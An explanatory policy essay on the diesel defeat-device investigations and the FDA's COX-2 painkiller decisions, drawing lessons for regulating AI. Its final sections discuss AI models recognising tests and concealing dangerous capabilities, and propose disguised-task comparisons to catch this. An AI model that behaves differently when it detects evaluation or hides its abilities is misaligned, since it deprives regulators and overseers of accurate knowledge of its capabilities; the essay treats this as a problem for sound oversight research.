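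The worst Euro 6 result, 1,104 mg/km for a Peugeot 3008, was nearly 14 times the limit, according to figures in AM Online (2016). The department warned against ranking the models because traffic and weather varied between tests.

Manufacturers said their cars reduced exhaust gas recirculation, a common way of limiting NOx, in cold weather because moisture and soot could clog the parts. EU law banned devices that weakened emissions controls in normal use, but made an exception for protecting the engine. The official test took place at 20 to 30°C, while the average temperature in Britain is 9°C. A car could therefore pass without detecting that it was being tested, and still pollute heavily for much of the year.

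The British department had seen evidence from manufacturers that supported this defence and asked the EU for clearer rules. The German transport minister, Alexander Dobrindt, was more sceptical. PropertyCasualty360 (2016) reported that he said the temperatures at which the controls shut down weren't justified, but that none of the models had illegal devices. *KBA report to exhaust scandal* (2016), a translated newspaper article, reported that investigators found high readings in 22 of the 53 models Germany tested and thought the makers had not adequately explained them.

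Carmakers agreed to voluntarily recall 630,000 vehicles, including Audis, Porsches, Mercedes and Opels. Daimler, which makes Mercedes, accounted for 247,000 of them and maintained that it had broken no rules. Refits began in September 2016 with 10,500 Porsche Macans, according to Wheels24 (2016). Each maker proposed its own fix, and the KBA checked that the fix cut NOx significantly without reducing power or raising fuel use. The first round of tests doesn't seem to have led directly to a fine for any carmaker other than Volkswagen, which agreed in January 2017 to pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties.

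The German government also left some cases to other countries, because in the EU the authority that approves a model is responsible for it. These included a 3-litre Audi A6, although Audi is German, and a Chevrolet whose maker had stopped selling cars in Europe. British officials had a similar difficulty, since other countries had approved 20 of the 37 models they tested.

### What the first round missed

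Some of the devices that investigators missed were in Volkswagen's own group. According to an internal German document in the Bundestag's files, the first checks found nothing wrong with an engine warm-up function in European cars, though the work was unfinished. In June 2017 the KBA ordered Audi to make its A7 and A8 models comply with the law. Opposition MPs asked whether newer Audis also had software that detected a test from the angle of the steering wheel. A car on rollers drives straight, so such software would still have detected the test if the order of the speeds had been reversed.

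The same month, the magazine Der Spiegel published tests showing high emissions from a Porsche Cayenne first registered in November 2016, more than a year after the scandal began. The MPs complained that outsiders had again found what the official commission had not. The government replied in the Bundestag's *Vorgehensweise der Untersuchungskommission bei Abschalteinrichtungen* (2017) that it would repeat the magazine's test under the same conditions, and that the KBA had started analysing control software as well as exhaust. In July the government ordered a recall of the Cayenne.

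After examining Fiat Chrysler vehicles under its expanded testing programme, the EPA accused the company in January 2017 of failing to disclose software that raised emissions in about 104,000 vehicles. In 2020 Daimler agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle US claims about roughly 250,000 diesel vehicles, without admitting liability. Later that year the EU's Court of Justice ruled that preventing an engine from clogging up did not justify a defeat device, which undercut the explanation investigators had heard in 2016.

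So the April 2016 finding was accurate but narrow. The testers had looked for one company's method of cheating and had not found it in other companies' cars. Readers could easily mistake this for a finding that those cars were legal, a conclusion that courts and regulators later rejected for some of them.

In response, regulators changed how they approved and tested cars. Dobrindt told the KBA to make manufacturers declare any engine-protection functions before approval and disclose how the software worked, according to a letter in the Bundestag's files. From 2017 the EU added a road test without a fixed pattern of speeds, and allowed independent organisations to run it on cars already on sale. Britain created a permanent unit to test vehicles, and DVSA's *Vehicle Market Surveillance Unit* (2023) shows that it was still testing them in 2019.

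### Vioxx and the class effect

Vioxx belonged to a group of painkillers called COX-2 inhibitors. Older drugs such as ibuprofen and naproxen block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. COX-1 helps protect the stomach, so companies developed drugs that mainly block COX-2, which is more involved in pain and inflammation. Merck withdrew Vioxx after a trial of about 2,600 people with a history of bowel polyps. In the trial, 46 people taking the drug had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 taking a placebo.

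A class effect is one that drugs share because they work in the same way. It was plausible here because blocking COX-2 reduces a substance that keeps blood vessels open but does not reduce another, made through COX-1, that helps blood clot. If that imbalance caused the heart attacks, the other COX-2 inhibitors should cause them too. But the drugs differed in dose, in how strongly they favoured COX-2 and in how long they stayed in the body, so the size of the risk could differ a lot.

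Pfizer made the two other COX-2 inhibitors on the US market, Celebrex and Bextra. In December 2004 a trial of Celebrex for preventing polyps stopped early. About 1% of people on placebo had died of heart disease or had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure, compared with 2.3% on 400 mg of Celebrex a day and 3.4% on 800 mg. A similar trial found no clear increase in risk. Bextra had raised the risk in short trials on patients recovering from heart surgery. For most of the older painkillers, nobody had run a long trial against placebo.

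In February 2005 the FDA's outside advisers agreed unanimously that all three COX-2 inhibitors raised the risk. They voted 31 to 1 to keep Celebrex on sale and 17 to 13 to keep Bextra. In April the FDA announced its decisions:

| Drug | Decision | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bextra | Asked Pfizer to withdraw it | Heart risk, plus rare but sometimes fatal skin reactions, with no clear advantage over other drugs |
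| Celebrex | Could stay on sale with the strongest type of warning | Benefits outweighed the risk for properly informed patients |
| Older prescription painkillers of this type, except aspirin | The same warning about heart risk | Too little evidence to show that they were safer |

Twenty-seven weeks after the withdrawal of Vioxx, the FDA concluded that the evidence was consistent with a class effect across old and new drugs, and that it could not rank the drugs by risk. It based the warnings on membership of the class, but used other evidence to decide which drugs had to leave the market.

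### A trial twelve years later

The FDA also asked Pfizer for a long safety trial of Celebrex. The cardiologist Steven Nissen led the trial, called PRECISION, and Pfizer paid for it. It enrolled 24,081 people with arthritis and a raised risk of heart disease, and randomly assigned them to Celebrex, ibuprofen or naproxen. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew which drug each patient was taking. The first patients joined in 2006, and the results appeared in November 2016.

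PRECISION used a non-inferiority test like the one described earlier. Celebrex would pass if its observed rate of heart attacks, strokes and related deaths was at most 12% higher than the other drug's and the confidence interval ruled out a rate more than 33% higher. These events happened to 2.3% of patients assigned to Celebrex, 2.5% of those assigned to naproxen and 2.7% of those assigned to ibuprofen. Celebrex's rate was 0.93 times naproxen's (95% interval 0.76 to 1.13) and 0.85 times ibuprofen's (0.70 to 1.04), so it passed both comparisons.

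About 69% of patients in PRECISION stopped taking their assigned drug during the trial, which tends to make the groups look alike and so makes a non-inferiority test easier to pass. Celebrex also passed when the investigators counted only events during treatment, but that comparison is no longer fully randomized. The average dose of Celebrex was about 209 mg a day, roughly half the lower dose in the polyp trial. Since no group took a placebo, the trial could show that Celebrex was about as safe as the older drugs at these doses, but not that any of them was safe.

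The trial didn't prove a class effect, but it supported the FDA's decision not to treat the older drugs as the safe alternative. Restricting Celebrex alone would probably have moved patients to drugs that were no better for their hearts.

### Lessons for testing AI models

AI models can also recognise tests, and the British method of changing one feature of the test at a time would work for them too. A regulator could give a model the same hacking task twice, once as an obvious exercise and once as ordinary-looking work, then compare the results. It should first try the method, as the British did with the Skodas, on a model that researchers have trained to hide its ability. Audi's case suggests that success on one such model wouldn't show that the method catches every kind of concealment.

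Results can differ between two versions of a test without any cheating. Cars emitted more on the road partly because of cold weather, and the KBA found that some high readings came from particle filters cleaning themselves. An AI model might likewise do worse on a disguised task because the disguise makes the task harder.

The car cases also suggest that the regulator should not define the capability by how the first company's model showed it. If that model broke into networks by stealing passwords, a test for password theft alone could clear a rival model that breaks in through software flaws.

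The painkiller decisions are the better precedent for acting on a class before testing each member, but they depended on a biological mechanism and a mild remedy. The evidence on biology suggests that similar scores or training methods are a weaker reason to expect AI models to share a capability. A warning label is also far less burdensome than a halt, and in the calculation at the start, a small *C* means that even a low probability justifies acting. The FDA's example therefore supports quickly putting extra monitoring or reporting duties on every leading developer, but it gives much less support to stopping them all from selling their models.

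### Where the comparisons break down

The cars and drugs were fixed products already on sale. The British testers could hire a car without asking its maker, and any pharmacist could supply the drugs for a trial. Celebrex was the same molecule in 2016 as in 2005, so a result that took more than a decade still applied to what patients were taking. But a finding about an AI model can be out of date within two months, and a regulator can get a model without asking its developer only if its weights are public.

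Correcting a problem late also fixes less of it. By June 2017, workshops had refitted about 1.77 million of the 2.46 million affected Volkswagen Group cars in Germany. Without the refit, those cars would have gone on polluting. A developer can update a model on its own servers even faster, but it can't update copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded.

Carmakers and drug companies also need official approval to sell their products, so they have a strong reason to cooperate when a regulator asks for an explanation or another trial. American and British AI developers need no such approval. But approval didn't guarantee good testing. Before 2015, for example, the KBA had no power to run road tests. A law that required AI models to pass one fixed test, without letting the regulator vary it, would have the same weakness.

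The car regulators also had a legal emissions limit in milligrams per kilometre, and the drug trials could count heart attacks and strokes. AI regulators have no agreed unit for measuring dangerous capabilities. They would be trying to act before any harm occurred, so they couldn't rely on injuries among users to find what the tests had missed.
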